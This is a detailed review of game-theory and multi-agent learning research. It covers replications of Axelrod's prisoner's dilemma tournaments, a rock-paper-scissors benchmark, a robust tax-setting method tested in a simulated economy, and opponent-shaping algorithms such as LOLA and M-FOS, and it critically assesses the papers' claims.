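Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, and the entrants had read his analysis of the first. They no longer knew how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect at the end. Tit-for-tat won again. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat that originally came third, won 31%. Axelrod ran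 the tournament once, so Borufsen's program could have won if the random choices had gone differently.

The programs also cooperated often, in 75% of moves on average. Knight and colleagues suggest that many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate with it.

### Mistakes and new opponents

Tit-for-tat performs badly with noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite of its intended move. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and they then take turns defecting. Each earns an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake may end the cycle or turn it into mutual defection. In a long enough match, all four outcomes become equally common and the average falls to 2.25, the same as for two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

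Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of error on each move. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and several programs from the middle of the ranking moved to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Its rules for escaping from alternating defections had been of little use in the original tournament. The researchers note that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have made their programs more forgiving if the rules had mentioned noise.

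Adding a few new opponents makes much less difference. The researchers took 209 other strategies from a public software library and added every combination of one, two, three or four of them to the original 63. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. But when they added all 209 at once, it dropped out of the top 16. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result for any of the original entries, and most of the programs above it had been trained by computer search.

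These results suggest that tit-for-tat is robust to small changes in the field of competing strategies but not to large ones. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had earlier found similar evidence in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and tit-for-tat never won.

The broadest test varied both the competing strategies and the rules. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew random groups of 3 to 195 strategies and ran four tournaments with each group: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. They did this 11,400 times, for a total of 45,600 tournaments (the title of their published dataset gives 45,686). The results for noise and random endings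 rest on far fewer tournaments, because they kept only those in which the chance of an error or an ending was at most 10% per round, which left only 117 tournaments with both.

They ranked each strategy by its median finishing position, scaled so that 0 is first and 1 is last. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an early version of the study, gives tit-for-tat a median of 0.34 in standard tournaments, about a third of the way down. The best strategy there had a median of 0.007. Ten of the top 15 were trained strategies from the 2017 study. Their success is weaker evidence of robustness because they had trained against strategies from the same library, so they mostly faced opponents they had already met in training.

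Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy did well in every kind of tournament, "with a few exceptions". One exception was a 16-state machine trained with 5% noise, which had a median of 0.05 or better in all four kinds, including those without noise. The researchers suggest that training with noise produces better generalists, as it often does elsewhere in machine learning. They also found that winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. If so, the right amount of cooperation depends on who else is playing, and a strategy that always cooperates the same amount will do badly when the population changes.

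A new kind of entrant can also defeat the purpose of a tournament. In a 2004 anniversary competition, a team from Southampton University took the top three places by submitting 60 programs that recognised one another by their moves and colluded to raise one member's score. Programs designed for independent opponents had no defence against this, even though the colluders used only the two moves in the table.

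### The rock-paper-scissors benchmark

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can do well by cooperating with everyone who cooperates back. Cooperation doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the benchmark by Lanctot and colleagues, a learning agent plays 1,000 throws against each of 43 programs. To score well, it has to predict their throws while keeping its own hard to predict.

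The population consists of 25 competition entries and 18 simpler programs. One simple program always plays rock, and another follows the digits of pi. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next move and derives six strategies from each, in case the opponent is predicting too. It plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, adds more predictors.

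Lanctot and colleagues calculate a player's aggregate score by taking its average return against the population and subtracting its within-population exploitability, which is its largest average loss to any one program.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
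| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Best regret minimiser | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| DQN | −194.49 | 693.13 | −887.62 |

Uniform random play wins, loses and draws a third of the time each, whatever the opponent throws. No opponent can therefore exploit it, but it also can't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

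To exploit an opponent's mistake, a player has to take a risk. Always playing paper earns 250 points a match against an opponent who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, but an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win all 1,000. A more cautious player who played paper in a tenth of the throws and chose at random in the rest would earn 25 points and risk losing 100. R-NaD, an algorithm designed to approach an equilibrium, ended up near the cautious extreme, with a return close to zero.

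The regret minimisers show the same trade-off as they gain memory. One of them, with no memory of the order of play, earned 60 points and lost at most 26. When it learned a separate strategy for each possible outcome of the previous throw, it earned 170 but lost up to 64. With the last two throws, it earned 174 but lost up to 122, so the extra memory mostly made it easier to exploit. A better design let it choose among a few simple rules, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, and it earned 158 and lost at most 18. A player that notices when its predictions are failing can therefore avoid much of the trade-off.

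Standard reinforcement learning did much worse when agents trained only against another learner of the same kind. DQN, a well-known deep learning method, lost to the average program by 194 points, and IMPALA, a more recent algorithm, won by only 16. When IMPALA trained against the 43 programs instead, it won by 220, so it could learn to exploit opponents if it met suitable ones in training.

PopRL builds on that result by training an IMPALA agent against the 43 programs and sometimes against another learning agent that looks for its weaknesses. The IMPALA agent must also predict which opponent it is facing, which helps it learn to tell them apart. However, it scored 258 against the same programs it trained on, whereas Greenberg's programmer did not know all the opponents Greenberg would face.

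Familiarity with opponents can also affect the score. When IMPALA trained against 33 of the programs and then played the other 10, its score fell to between 120 and 130. That is still well above zero, so a good part of what it learned carried over to new opponents in the same game.

In the second test, a neural network learned to predict moves from games among 30 randomly chosen programs. It was right 69.1% of the time for those programs and 55.7% of the time in games among the other 13, where guessing would give about 33%. Its accuracy was 57.8% when only the program it was predicting was new, and 67.4% when only that program's opponent was new. Most of the drop therefore came from predicting unfamiliar strategies, and little came from familiar strategies facing new opponents.

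The 43 programs' average worst loss was about a third higher against trained attackers than against one another. The learning agents were mostly tested without trained attackers, which takes less computation, so PopRL's exploitability figure of 10.98 is a lower bound.

The gap is far larger for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers showed it the moves so far and asked it to guess the next one, and their software always played the move that beat the guess. An opponent with a copy of the model could work out each move in advance and win every throw. The agent's strict exploitability is therefore 1,000, although no program in the population beat it by more than 45.80.

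The benchmark is still in use. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies the same three measures to strategies that language models write as computer programs. It also tests these strategies in repeated Leduc poker against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy in every hand.

### Language models and games they have read about

Chinchilla wasn't trained on the benchmark, but its training text, like that of any large language model, probably included material about rock-paper-scissors. This seems unlikely to explain its score. General advice about the game doesn't reveal what a particular opponent will do next, and the model won only 9 points a match against the program that follows the digits of pi. Its aggregate score also rose steadily with size, from −212.9 for the smallest of four versions to 155.2 for the largest, possibly because larger versions are better at finding patterns.

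In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and they played each pairing 20 times. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, and that the models were nice, retaliatory and forgiving.

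But the prompt identified the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma and listed Axelrod's payoffs. Decades of books, articles and software documentation explain why players in that exact game should be nice, retaliate and forgive. A model could repeat this advice without working out anything about its opponent. A better test would disguise the game, or change the payoffs so that the advice is wrong.

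The study has other weaknesses. It doesn't name the models it tested, and its comparison with people used only ten participants. In its results table, the model took 3.7 rounds to adjust to a change in the opponent's strategy and people took 5.4, yet the introduction lists as a finding that models adapt worse than humans. The study also treats wins as a sign of success. Tit-for-tat never wins a match in this game and a player who always defects never loses one, so a high number of wins is weak evidence that a player earned much.

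### Using these results in larger games

Small repeated games are good for showing that something is possible. Axelrod's tournaments demonstrated that self-interested programs can sustain cooperation by reciprocating, without communication or an outside authority. One working example is enough to establish this, so the result holds even though the ranking of strategies later changed.

They are also good at exposing bad methods, since poor navigation can't explain a result like DQN's loss of 194 points a match. A failure here is direct evidence against a method that is supposed to produce robust play in general. It is weaker evidence that the method will fail in a particular larger game, where the opponents may be different and the state of the world may reveal what a player would otherwise have to remember.

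Success in a matrix game is harder to carry over to a large game. Tit-for-tat is normally told its partner's last move exactly, and it fell out of the top ten at an error rate of 1%. A gridworld player has to infer its partner's behaviour from a partial view, and will probably misjudge it far more than 1% of the time. A tournament with noise imitates some of these mistakes but makes them at random, whereas errors of perception may recur in the same situations, and an opponent may learn to cause them.

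Varying the opponents also cannot make up for an action the game lacks. All 272 programs in the largest of Knight and colleagues' tournaments could only cooperate or defect. None could stop its partner from defecting, as a player in a gridworld can.

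## Robust rule-setting: the same method in a matrix game and a simulated economy

Running a method in both a small game and a large one can show whether it works in both, which a tournament inside the small game cannot. Zhao and colleagues did this with a method for training a principal, a player who sets rules that the others respond to. They tested it in games built on payoff tables and in a simulated economy, where the principal sets taxes and the other players work, trade and pay those taxes. They claim robust results in both, but the evidence is fairly good for the payoff-table games and much weaker for the economy.

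### Preparing for the worst plausible response

A game in which one player commits to a policy before the others move is a Stackelberg game, and the players who respond are its followers. With a single follower, the principal can work out the best reply to each policy and choose accordingly. Several followers may settle into any of many equilibria, so Zhao and colleagues train the principal for the worst. Their objective is

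max over *x*₀ of min over *x* in *X*(*x*₀) of *u*₀(*x*₀, *x*)

Here *x*₀ is the principal's policy, *x* is the followers' joint behaviour, and *u*₀ is the principal's expected payoff. *X*(*x*₀) is the set of responses the principal wants protection against.

If *X* includes every possible response, the principal has to prepare for followers who would ruin themselves to hurt the principal. But *X* is usually empty if it includes only behaviour that is best for each follower whatever the others do. Zhao and colleagues start with the followers' coarse correlated equilibria (CCE) and add a slack, ε, so that *X* includes any response in which no follower could gain more than ε by switching in advance to one fixed action.

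An example they call Samuelson's game shows why the slack is useful. The principal picks the row and a single follower picks the column.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| B | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

The follower always earns 1 more from L than from R, so a principal who trusts it to be perfectly rational plays T and expects 100. But if the follower plays R, a principal who played T earns 50 instead of 100. With a slack of ε (up to 1), the follower may play R with probability ε, so T guarantees only 100 − 50ε. B always earns 99, so it is the safer choice for any slack above 0.02.

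Zhao and colleagues argue that the slack covers three kinds of imperfect follower. Followers may fall short of their best payoff by some amount γ, in which case a slack of γ is enough by definition. The principal may also be wrong about their rewards by up to γ. This needs a slack of 2γ, because the payoff from staying and the payoff from switching can each be off by γ. (The published formula puts the factor of two on the other case, which looks like a slip.)

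The remaining kind of follower is far-sighted and accepts a loss now for a gain later. The formula then sets the slack to at least *U*, the follower's largest possible payoff. If payoffs range from 0 to *U*, no follower can gain more than *U* by switching, so a slack that large allows every possible response. Protecting against far-sighted followers therefore means assuming they might do anything, an assumption the researchers set out to avoid.

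### Smooth games

Finding the worst CCE is NP-hard. Barman and Ligett showed in 2015 that it can be just as hard even to tell whether the followers have any CCE that is worse for the principal than the best one. A principal who has found one good equilibrium may therefore have no quick way to learn whether a worse one exists.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the type of game. Suppose the players want to minimise costs, and let *C* be their total cost. Take any two outcomes, *x* and *x*\*. Let each player in turn switch alone from its part in *x* to its part in *x*\*, while everyone else stays at *x*, and add up the costs that the switching players incur. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes, this sum is at most

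λ*C*(*x*\*) + μ*C*(*x*)

If *x* is a CCE, no player can lower its cost by switching alone, so *C*(*x*) is also at most λ*C*(*x*\*) + μ*C*(*x*). When μ is below 1, rearranging gives

*C*(*x*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × *C*(*x*\*)

The robust price of anarchy, ρ = λ/(1 − μ), is an upper bound on the cost of selfish play relative to that of the best available outcome.

Their main theorem uses this limit to search for bad equilibria. For games with a compact description, it gives an algorithm that finds an approximate CCE in which the harm to the principal is at least 1/ρ of the greatest harm in any CCE, minus a small error. The running time is polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions, ρ and the precision required. The theorem requires smoothness in both the original game and a modified game where every follower's only aim is to harm the principal.

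The algorithm guesses a level of harm and looks for joint play that reaches it without giving any follower a reason to switch. In each round, it gives more weight to whichever of these conditions the play so far violates most, then has no-regret learners play a game with payoffs based on those weights. If the average play across rounds never meets the conditions, the guess was too high and the algorithm tries a lower one.

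Linear congestion games, in which drivers choose between roads whose delays rise in proportion to traffic, are a standard example of smooth games. Their robust price of anarchy is 5/2, so the theorem gives a loose guarantee that the algorithm will find an equilibrium with at least 1/2.5, or 0.4, of the greatest harm. Suppose harm is 100 minus the principal's payoff, and the worst equilibrium leaves the principal with 10. The harm there is 90, but the algorithm only has to find an equilibrium with a harm of 36, so it could estimate the principal's worst-case payoff as 64.

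Zhao and colleagues do not check whether the simulated economy is smooth. They give no λ or μ for it, and the inequality would have to hold for every pair of joint policies in a game of 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that nobody has a working implementation of the theorem's algorithm for the games in their experiments. The theorem is a reason to try the method they ran, but it does not guarantee anything about the results.

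### The method they ran

The practical version repeats these steps:

1. Estimate each follower's regret, here meaning how much more it could earn by changing its policy alone. In the full method, a copy of each follower trains on its own reward for a few batches, and its improvement is the estimate.
2. Compare the estimate with ε. If the regret is higher, increase the follower's weight *w*, which controls how much it cares about its own reward. If the regret is lower, reduce *w*.
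3. Train the followers in self-play on the altered reward (*w* × own reward − principal's reward) / (1 + *w*).
4. Train the principal, at a slower learning rate, against the followers that result.

A follower with a very large *w* is an ordinary self-interested player, and one with a *w* of 0 cares only about hurting the principal. The slack determines how much of its own reward a follower will give up to hurt the principal.

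The researchers made three changes to get from the theorem to this program. They dropped the search over levels of harm, used one weight per follower instead of one for every action it might switch to, and replaced the no-regret learners with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The theorem's proof depends on the no-regret property, which PPO does not guarantee. The researchers write that replacing the learners in this way usually causes no problems in practice, which may be true.

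The published pseudocode also has the second step backwards. It reduces *w* when regret is above ε, which would make an overly hostile follower even more hostile. This is probably a misprint, because regret rose with ε in the first experiment, as it should if the program adjusts the weight in the right direction.

### Two games built on payoff tables

The first experiment tests only the search for bad responses. Two followers share a position on a 4 by 4 payoff table. One can move it up or down and the other left or right, and at each of 500 steps both collect the current cell's payoffs. The table has a single Nash equilibrium, where selfish play leaves both followers badly off. The principal takes no actions but earns a lot when the followers are at that equilibrium.

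Ordinary multi-agent training led the followers to the equilibrium, and so did the new method with a small ε. As ε increased, the followers moved away from the equilibrium, which reduced the principal's earnings and increased the followers' own regret. This is what the method is supposed to do, and the game is small enough that the right answer is known. None of the fixed weights tested reached the same range of outcomes as adjusting the weights.

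The second experiment has a principal who acts, moving with three followers through a randomly generated table of 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 cells, again for 500 steps. Zhao and colleagues call this a matrix game, but the position changes with the players' actions, so it is strictly a Markov game with 2,401 states. Because it already has movement and a long horizon, it differs less from the simulated economy than a reader would expect from the name "matrix game".

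Principals were trained against several types of follower, and each principal was tested against all the types. Adversarial followers subtract *Q* times the principal's reward from their own. Risk-averse followers value each extra unit of reward less as they earn more, and η sets the strength of this effect.

| Followers in the test | Plain training, original followers | Adversarial training, *Q* = 1 | Robust method, ε = −10 | Robust method, ε = 50 |
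|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 104 ± 50.5 | 131 ± 63.1 | 227 ± 50.8 | 221 ± 80.8 |
| Adversarial, *Q* = 0.25 | −5.8 ± 34.1 | −23 ± 10.1 | 48.9 ± 12.4 | 48.3 ± 29.7 |
| Adversarial, *Q* = 1 | −232 ± 29.3 | −47 ± 8.2 | −137 ± 43.1 | −53 ± 14.0 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | 383 ± 14.4 | 286 ± 35.1 | 265 ± 41.8 | 460 ± 33.9 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.2 | 352 ± 42.6 | 290 ± 36.0 | 292 ± 38.3 | 481 ± 38.6 |

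With ε = 50, the robust method matches or beats every other training method on every type of follower, allowing for the margins. It improves most on plain training against strongly adversarial followers, by 179 points. The margins appear from the caption to be standard errors, in which case this gain is more than five times the standard error of the difference.

However, these followers are not very different from the ones in training. Dividing the altered reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best, so a training follower with weight *w* has the same aims as an adversarial follower with *Q* = 1/*w*. The weights start at 8, and a follower whose weight falls to 1 is the *Q* = 1 type. The risk-averse followers are a better test of unfamiliar behaviour. Against them, the method scores 77 and 129 points more than plain training, and each gain is about two standard errors.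 With the slack ε set to −10, it does worse than plain training in both cases, so the choice of slack matters.

On the original followers, the robust method scores 221 and plain training scores 104. This is odd, because a principal trained on exactly those followers should be hard to beat on them, and a cautious one should normally do somewhat worse. The difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Plain training may also often get stuck on poor policies, in which case part of the robust method's advantage comes from better learning rather than robustness.

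The researchers trained 20 principals per method and reported the best 10. The main text says they chose these using a validation set, while the appendix says they dropped the bottom 10 evaluation runs. If they selected on the test scores, and those scores follow a bell curve, the average rises by nearly 0.8 standard deviations. This favours methods with erratic results, and the researchers describe their method as somewhat noisy. Dropping the worst runs is also a strange choice in a study of robustness, because a rule-setter in actual use might be one of them.

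### Taxing a simulated economy

The economy comes from earlier work by two of the same researchers. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained taxpayers and a tax-setting planner together. They also started small, with one-step economies for which economic theory gives the best tax, and the planner found that tax. They then trained new planners in a larger, spatial world.

In that world, agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some are better builders than others. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which reuses the simulation, describes how the skilled builders learn to buy materials instead of gathering them. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each tax period.

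Zhao and colleagues used four taxpayers on a 25 by 25 grid for 1,000 steps. The planner maximises equality times productivity:

(1 − *N*/(*N* − 1) × Gini index of incomes) × total income

where *N* is the number of taxpayers. The first factor is 1 if all incomes are equal and 0 if one taxpayer earns everything. Each taxpayer's reward is

(*z*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − labour

where *z* is its wealth after tax. A higher η makes extra wealth less attractive. For a taxpayer who already has 100 coins, one more is worth about 0.60 units of labour when η is 0.11, 0.35 at the training value of 0.23, and 0.29 at 0.27. The tests also vary α, a training bonus for varied behaviour that makes taxpayers act more randomly. It was 0.025 in training.

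The robust method was compared with AI Economist planners and three standard policies. The standard policies are no tax, the 2018 US federal tax schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets rates using the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax.

| Taxpayers in the test | No taxes | US federal | Saez | Robust method, ε = −30 | AI Economist, original | Best of all ten policies |
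|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 326 ± 1 | 335 ± 8 | 381 ± 1 | 375 ± 9 | 386 ± 2 | 386 |
| η = 0.11 | 527 ± 2 | 637 ± 5 | 597 ± 3 | 646 ± 6 | 628 ± 5 | 683 |
| η = 0.19 | 427 ± 1 | 497 ± 2 | 487 ± 4 | 514 ± 12 | 515 ± 1 | 543 |
| η = 0.27 | 162 ± 1 | 150 ± 2 | 189 ± 1 | 164 ± 9 | 123 ± 13 | 189 |
| α = 0.25 | 248 ± 2 | 270 ± 1 | 265 ± 0 | 266 ± 2 | 267 ± 0 | 270 |
| α = 2.5 | 112 ± 0 | 121 ± 0 | 127 ± 0 | 131 ± 2 | 129 ± 1 | 135 |

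The last column includes five more AI Economist planners, each trained on one of the altered types of taxpayer.

According to the abstract, the learned tax improves welfare by 15%, "even when facing previously unseen boundedly rational RL taxpayers". But the 15% matches the improvement over no taxes with the original taxpayers (375 against 326), which the tax was trained with. With the unseen types, the improvement over no taxes ranges from 1% at η = 0.27 to 23% at η = 0.11. The original AI Economist improves on no taxes by 18% with the original taxpayers, so the 15% is not evidence for the robust method in particular.

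Zhao and colleagues also claim that their method scores within standard error of the best policy for every type of taxpayer. Even if we add the two policies' margins together, this is true only for the original taxpayers, where the gap of 11 equals the combined margin. At η = 0.11, for example, the gap is 37 and the combined margin is 13. Some of the best policies for the other types are specialists trained on that type, so they are hard to match, but the claim covers them too.

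The text's third claim is that the method consistently beats or ties both the AI Economist and the standard taxes. This is about right for the original AI Economist. The claim fails clearly for the standard taxes at η = 0.27, where the Saez formula scores 189 and the robust method scores 164. It also fails narrowly at α = 0.25, where the federal schedule leads the robust method by 4 with a combined margin of 3.

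Dividing each score by the best one for the same taxpayers puts the six tests on one scale.

| Tax policy | Average share of best | Lowest share | Average without η = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 83% | 77% | 83% |
| US federal | 90% | 79% | 92% |
| Saez | 95% | 87% | 94% |
| Robust method | 95% | 87% | 96% |
| AI Economist, original | 91% | 65% | 96% |

By this measure, the robust method is about as good as the Saez formula in both the average and the worst case. Its advantage over the original AI Economist comes almost entirely from the taxpayers with η = 0.27, whom the researchers also used for tuning. They trained 15 planners with the robust method, kept the nine that did best in a validation economy with η = 0.27, and chose ε by validation reward. They did not select the AI Economist planners this way. The robust method's score at η = 0.27 is therefore not a fair test on unseen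 taxpayers, and without that score the robust method and the AI Economist are level.

For every method, they then kept only the best three of nine evaluation runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, those three average about one standard deviation above the mean of all nine.

Low scores at η = 0.27 may also be partly due to a learning problem rather than a lack of robustness. Even the AI Economist planner that trained on taxpayers with η = 0.27 scored only 137 with them, less than the 162 for no taxes. Training with more varied opponents would not necessarily help a planner find a better policy for these taxpayers.

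The tests in the simulated economy also leave out the most relevant case, taxpayers who are willing to hurt themselves to hurt the principal. Some followers in the matrix game were like this, and the method trains for such responses. The six taxpayer types show how the tax performs under different tastes and more random behaviour, but they reveal little about its worst case.

The size of the AI Economist's own advantage is also uncertain. *The AI Economist* (2020) reports a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than standard policies, including the Saez formula. *The AI Economist* (2021) reports an improvement of over 12% in a four-agent world. In Zhao and colleagues' table, the lead is 1.3%. The comparison clearly depends on the set-up, and differences in the layout or in the tuning of the Saez formula could explain the range of results. In the 2020 paper's experiment with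 human participants, the learned tax achieved a trade-off similar to that of the Saez formula.

### What carried over from one game to the other

The researchers transferred only the method from the payoff-table game to the economy. They ran the same procedure with new networks and settings, and reused no policy, weights or other learned components.

| | Payoff-table game | Economy |
|---|---|---|
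| Steps per episode | 500 | 1,000 |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 450,000, then 20,000 |
| Memory in the networks | None | 128 units (taxpayers), 256 (planner) |
| Starting weight *w* | 8 | 20 |
| Slack ε | 50 and −10 | −30 |
| Runs kept | 10 of 20 | 3 of 9 |

Even the main finding about how to set the slack, ε, did not carry over. In the matrix game, a large positive ε gave the best results, and the researchers concluded that robustness improves as ε grows. In the economy, they tried only zero and negative values (0, −10, −20, −30 and −40).

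A negative slack is hard to reconcile with the theory. A follower can always keep its present policy, so its true regret is at least zero at any point in training, and no response can satisfy a limit of −30. Estimated regret can be negative, because a few more batches of training sometimes make a follower worse. But if the estimates stay near zero, the method will keep increasing each taxpayer's weight on its own reward, and training will drift towards ordinary self-play. Zhao and colleagues write that the method stops looking for hostile responses when ε is small. This would explain why the robust method and the original AI Economist score within 3% of each other on five of the six types of taxpayer. The tax results may therefore be weak evidence about training against worst-case responses, even though the procedure has the same name in both games.

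### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the tax experiment. Other researchers rebuilt the AI Economist's planner, the competitor in that experiment, in other simulated economies for *Large Legislative Models* (2024). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats that planner's 12% lead over Saez but qualifies it with "reportedly".

Further theoretical work has mostly dealt with the problem of multiple equilibria. *Social Environment Design* (2024) notes that solving a Stackelberg game with several followers is NP-hard even when their equilibria have a special structure, unless the followers are independent. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) uses the same pessimistic objective as Zhao and colleagues. It also finds exact equilibria awkward to work with and reformulates the problem.

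Other papers remove the ambiguity instead of preparing for the worst. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) observes that learning methods typically assume the followers have only one equilibrium, and proposes that the leader steer them towards a chosen one. A tax-setter may not have enough influence over the followers to do this. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of equilibrium for players who make mistakes and dislike risk. This equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the game, so a small error in the model should not cause behaviour to change suddenly, as it does in Samuelson's game.

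Guarantees are stronger with a single follower. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) proves that a principal facing one no-regret learner can get close to its ideal Stackelberg payoff, and that the shortfall shrinks as the learner's average regret falls. A tax-setter cannot rely on this guarantee, because taxpayers also respond to one another.

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) report the closest successor to the tax experiment in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies against adversaries in a macroeconomic simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They report that the policies withstood the kinds of change used in training and some that were not. This supports adversarial training in large simulations more directly than Zhao and colleagues' table, but it cannot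 show whether a small game would have predicted the result, because the experiments were run in the simulator itself.

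## Learning to influence other learners: from the prisoner's dilemma to gridworlds and language games

Zhao and colleagues trained a tax-setter to prepare for bad responses from the people it taxes. In opponent shaping, an agent also tries to change the responses. If the other players are still learning, an agent's behaviour affects what they learn, and so how they treat it later. Researchers have run several shaping methods in both matrix games and gridworlds, and one of them in games between language models. They nearly always trained new agents for each game, so the results mostly show whether the methods carry over, not whether the learned strategies do.

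### Why independent learners defect

An independent or "naive" learner treats the other players as a fixed part of its surroundings. After each episode, it adjusts its policy parameters, θ₁, in the direction that would have increased its own expected return, *J*₁:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁*J*₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₂ is the partner's policy, α is the learning rate, and ∇₁ is the slope with respect to θ₁.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p* after the learner cooperates and *q* after it defects. With the usual payoffs, always cooperating earns 3*p* a round in the long run, and always defecting earns 1 + 4*q*. If the partner starts out playing at random, *p* = *q* = 0.5, so cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3. Cooperating earns more only if *p* > (1 + 4*q*)/3, which requires a partner who reciprocates strongly. Neither learner is likely to start that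 way, so both learn to defect. Once both defect, neither can gain by changing alone.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, describe two general problems behind this result. First, most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, including very bad ones, and the naive update does nothing to select a good one. Second, the update does not account for the partner changing at the same time.

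### LOLA and the partner's next step

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent shaping in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Their method, LOLA, assumes that the partner is a naive learner about to take one step, and evaluates the agent's policy after that step:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁*J*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂*J*₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The partner's step, Δθ₂, depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour affects what the partner finds rewarding. LOLA differentiates through that step (*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2022). For a small η, this adds a term to the naive update that multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy by how much the agent can cause that change. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that returns cooperation makes cooperating more rewarding for its partner. The partner then learns to cooperate more, which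 benefits the agent. Two LOLA agents with simple policies usually learn something close to tit-for-tat.

But each LOLA agent assumes the other is a naive learner, so when two play each other, both are wrong. In the Tandem game, one of the tests in *COLA* (2022), two players choose numbers *x* and *y*, and try to minimise (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y* respectively. Naive learners stop when *x* + *y* = 1, with a loss of 0 each if they started with *x* = *y*. Each LOLA agent expects the other to lower its number in response to an increase, so both raise their numbers further. If η is 0.1, they settle at *x* + *y* ≈ 1.31, with a loss of about 0.41 each.

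Looking further ahead can make this worse. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they anticipate a few steps of their partner's learning. When they anticipate many steps, the simulated partner differs too much from the real one, and both agents try to extort each other and score poorly. A new naive learner trained against one of these agents ended up cooperating on unfair terms. Changing only the number of steps therefore turned a cooperative method into an exploitative one in the same matrix game.

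LOLA also needs the partner's parameters, or a model of the partner fitted to its actions, and its second derivatives are noisy to estimate.

### From extortion to cooperation

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids these derivatives by treating the partner's whole learning process as a game. In the method, M-FOS, each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and the payoff is the return from that episode. The agent maximises its total return over many episodes (100 in the matrix games), so it can accept a low return now to influence what its partner learns. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS discovered zero-determinant extortion when it played naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

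M-FOS agents can also learn to cooperate with each other if they start by playing only naive learners and gradually switch to playing other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent playing naive learners learns to extort them, because it can see that its behaviour changes theirs. An extortion policy rewards its partner for cooperating more, so when two extorters train together, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The researchers got the same result by training agents in a mixed group of naive and shaping agents. Shaping agents trained only with each other stayed in mutual defection, because none of them could watch another agent learn.

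These findings came from exact calculations, which are possible only in small games. When the researchers switched to learning from sampled play with a neural network, agents using the M-FOS update rule ended up in mutual defection, even in the mixed group. The payoff table was the same, so a shaping method can fail even in a matrix game.

Meulemans and colleagues trace the failure of M-FOS to how it handles batches. A naive learner usually averages over a batch of *B* games before it updates. A shaper's action in one game has only about 1/*B* of the influence on that update, but the update then changes the partner's behaviour in all *B* games. The shaper should therefore count later returns across the whole batch and scale down the return from the current game. The M-FOS rule gives the current game too much weight, and so gives the benefits of shaping too little. They derived a rule with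 the correct weights, COALA-PG, and agents that used it extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another.

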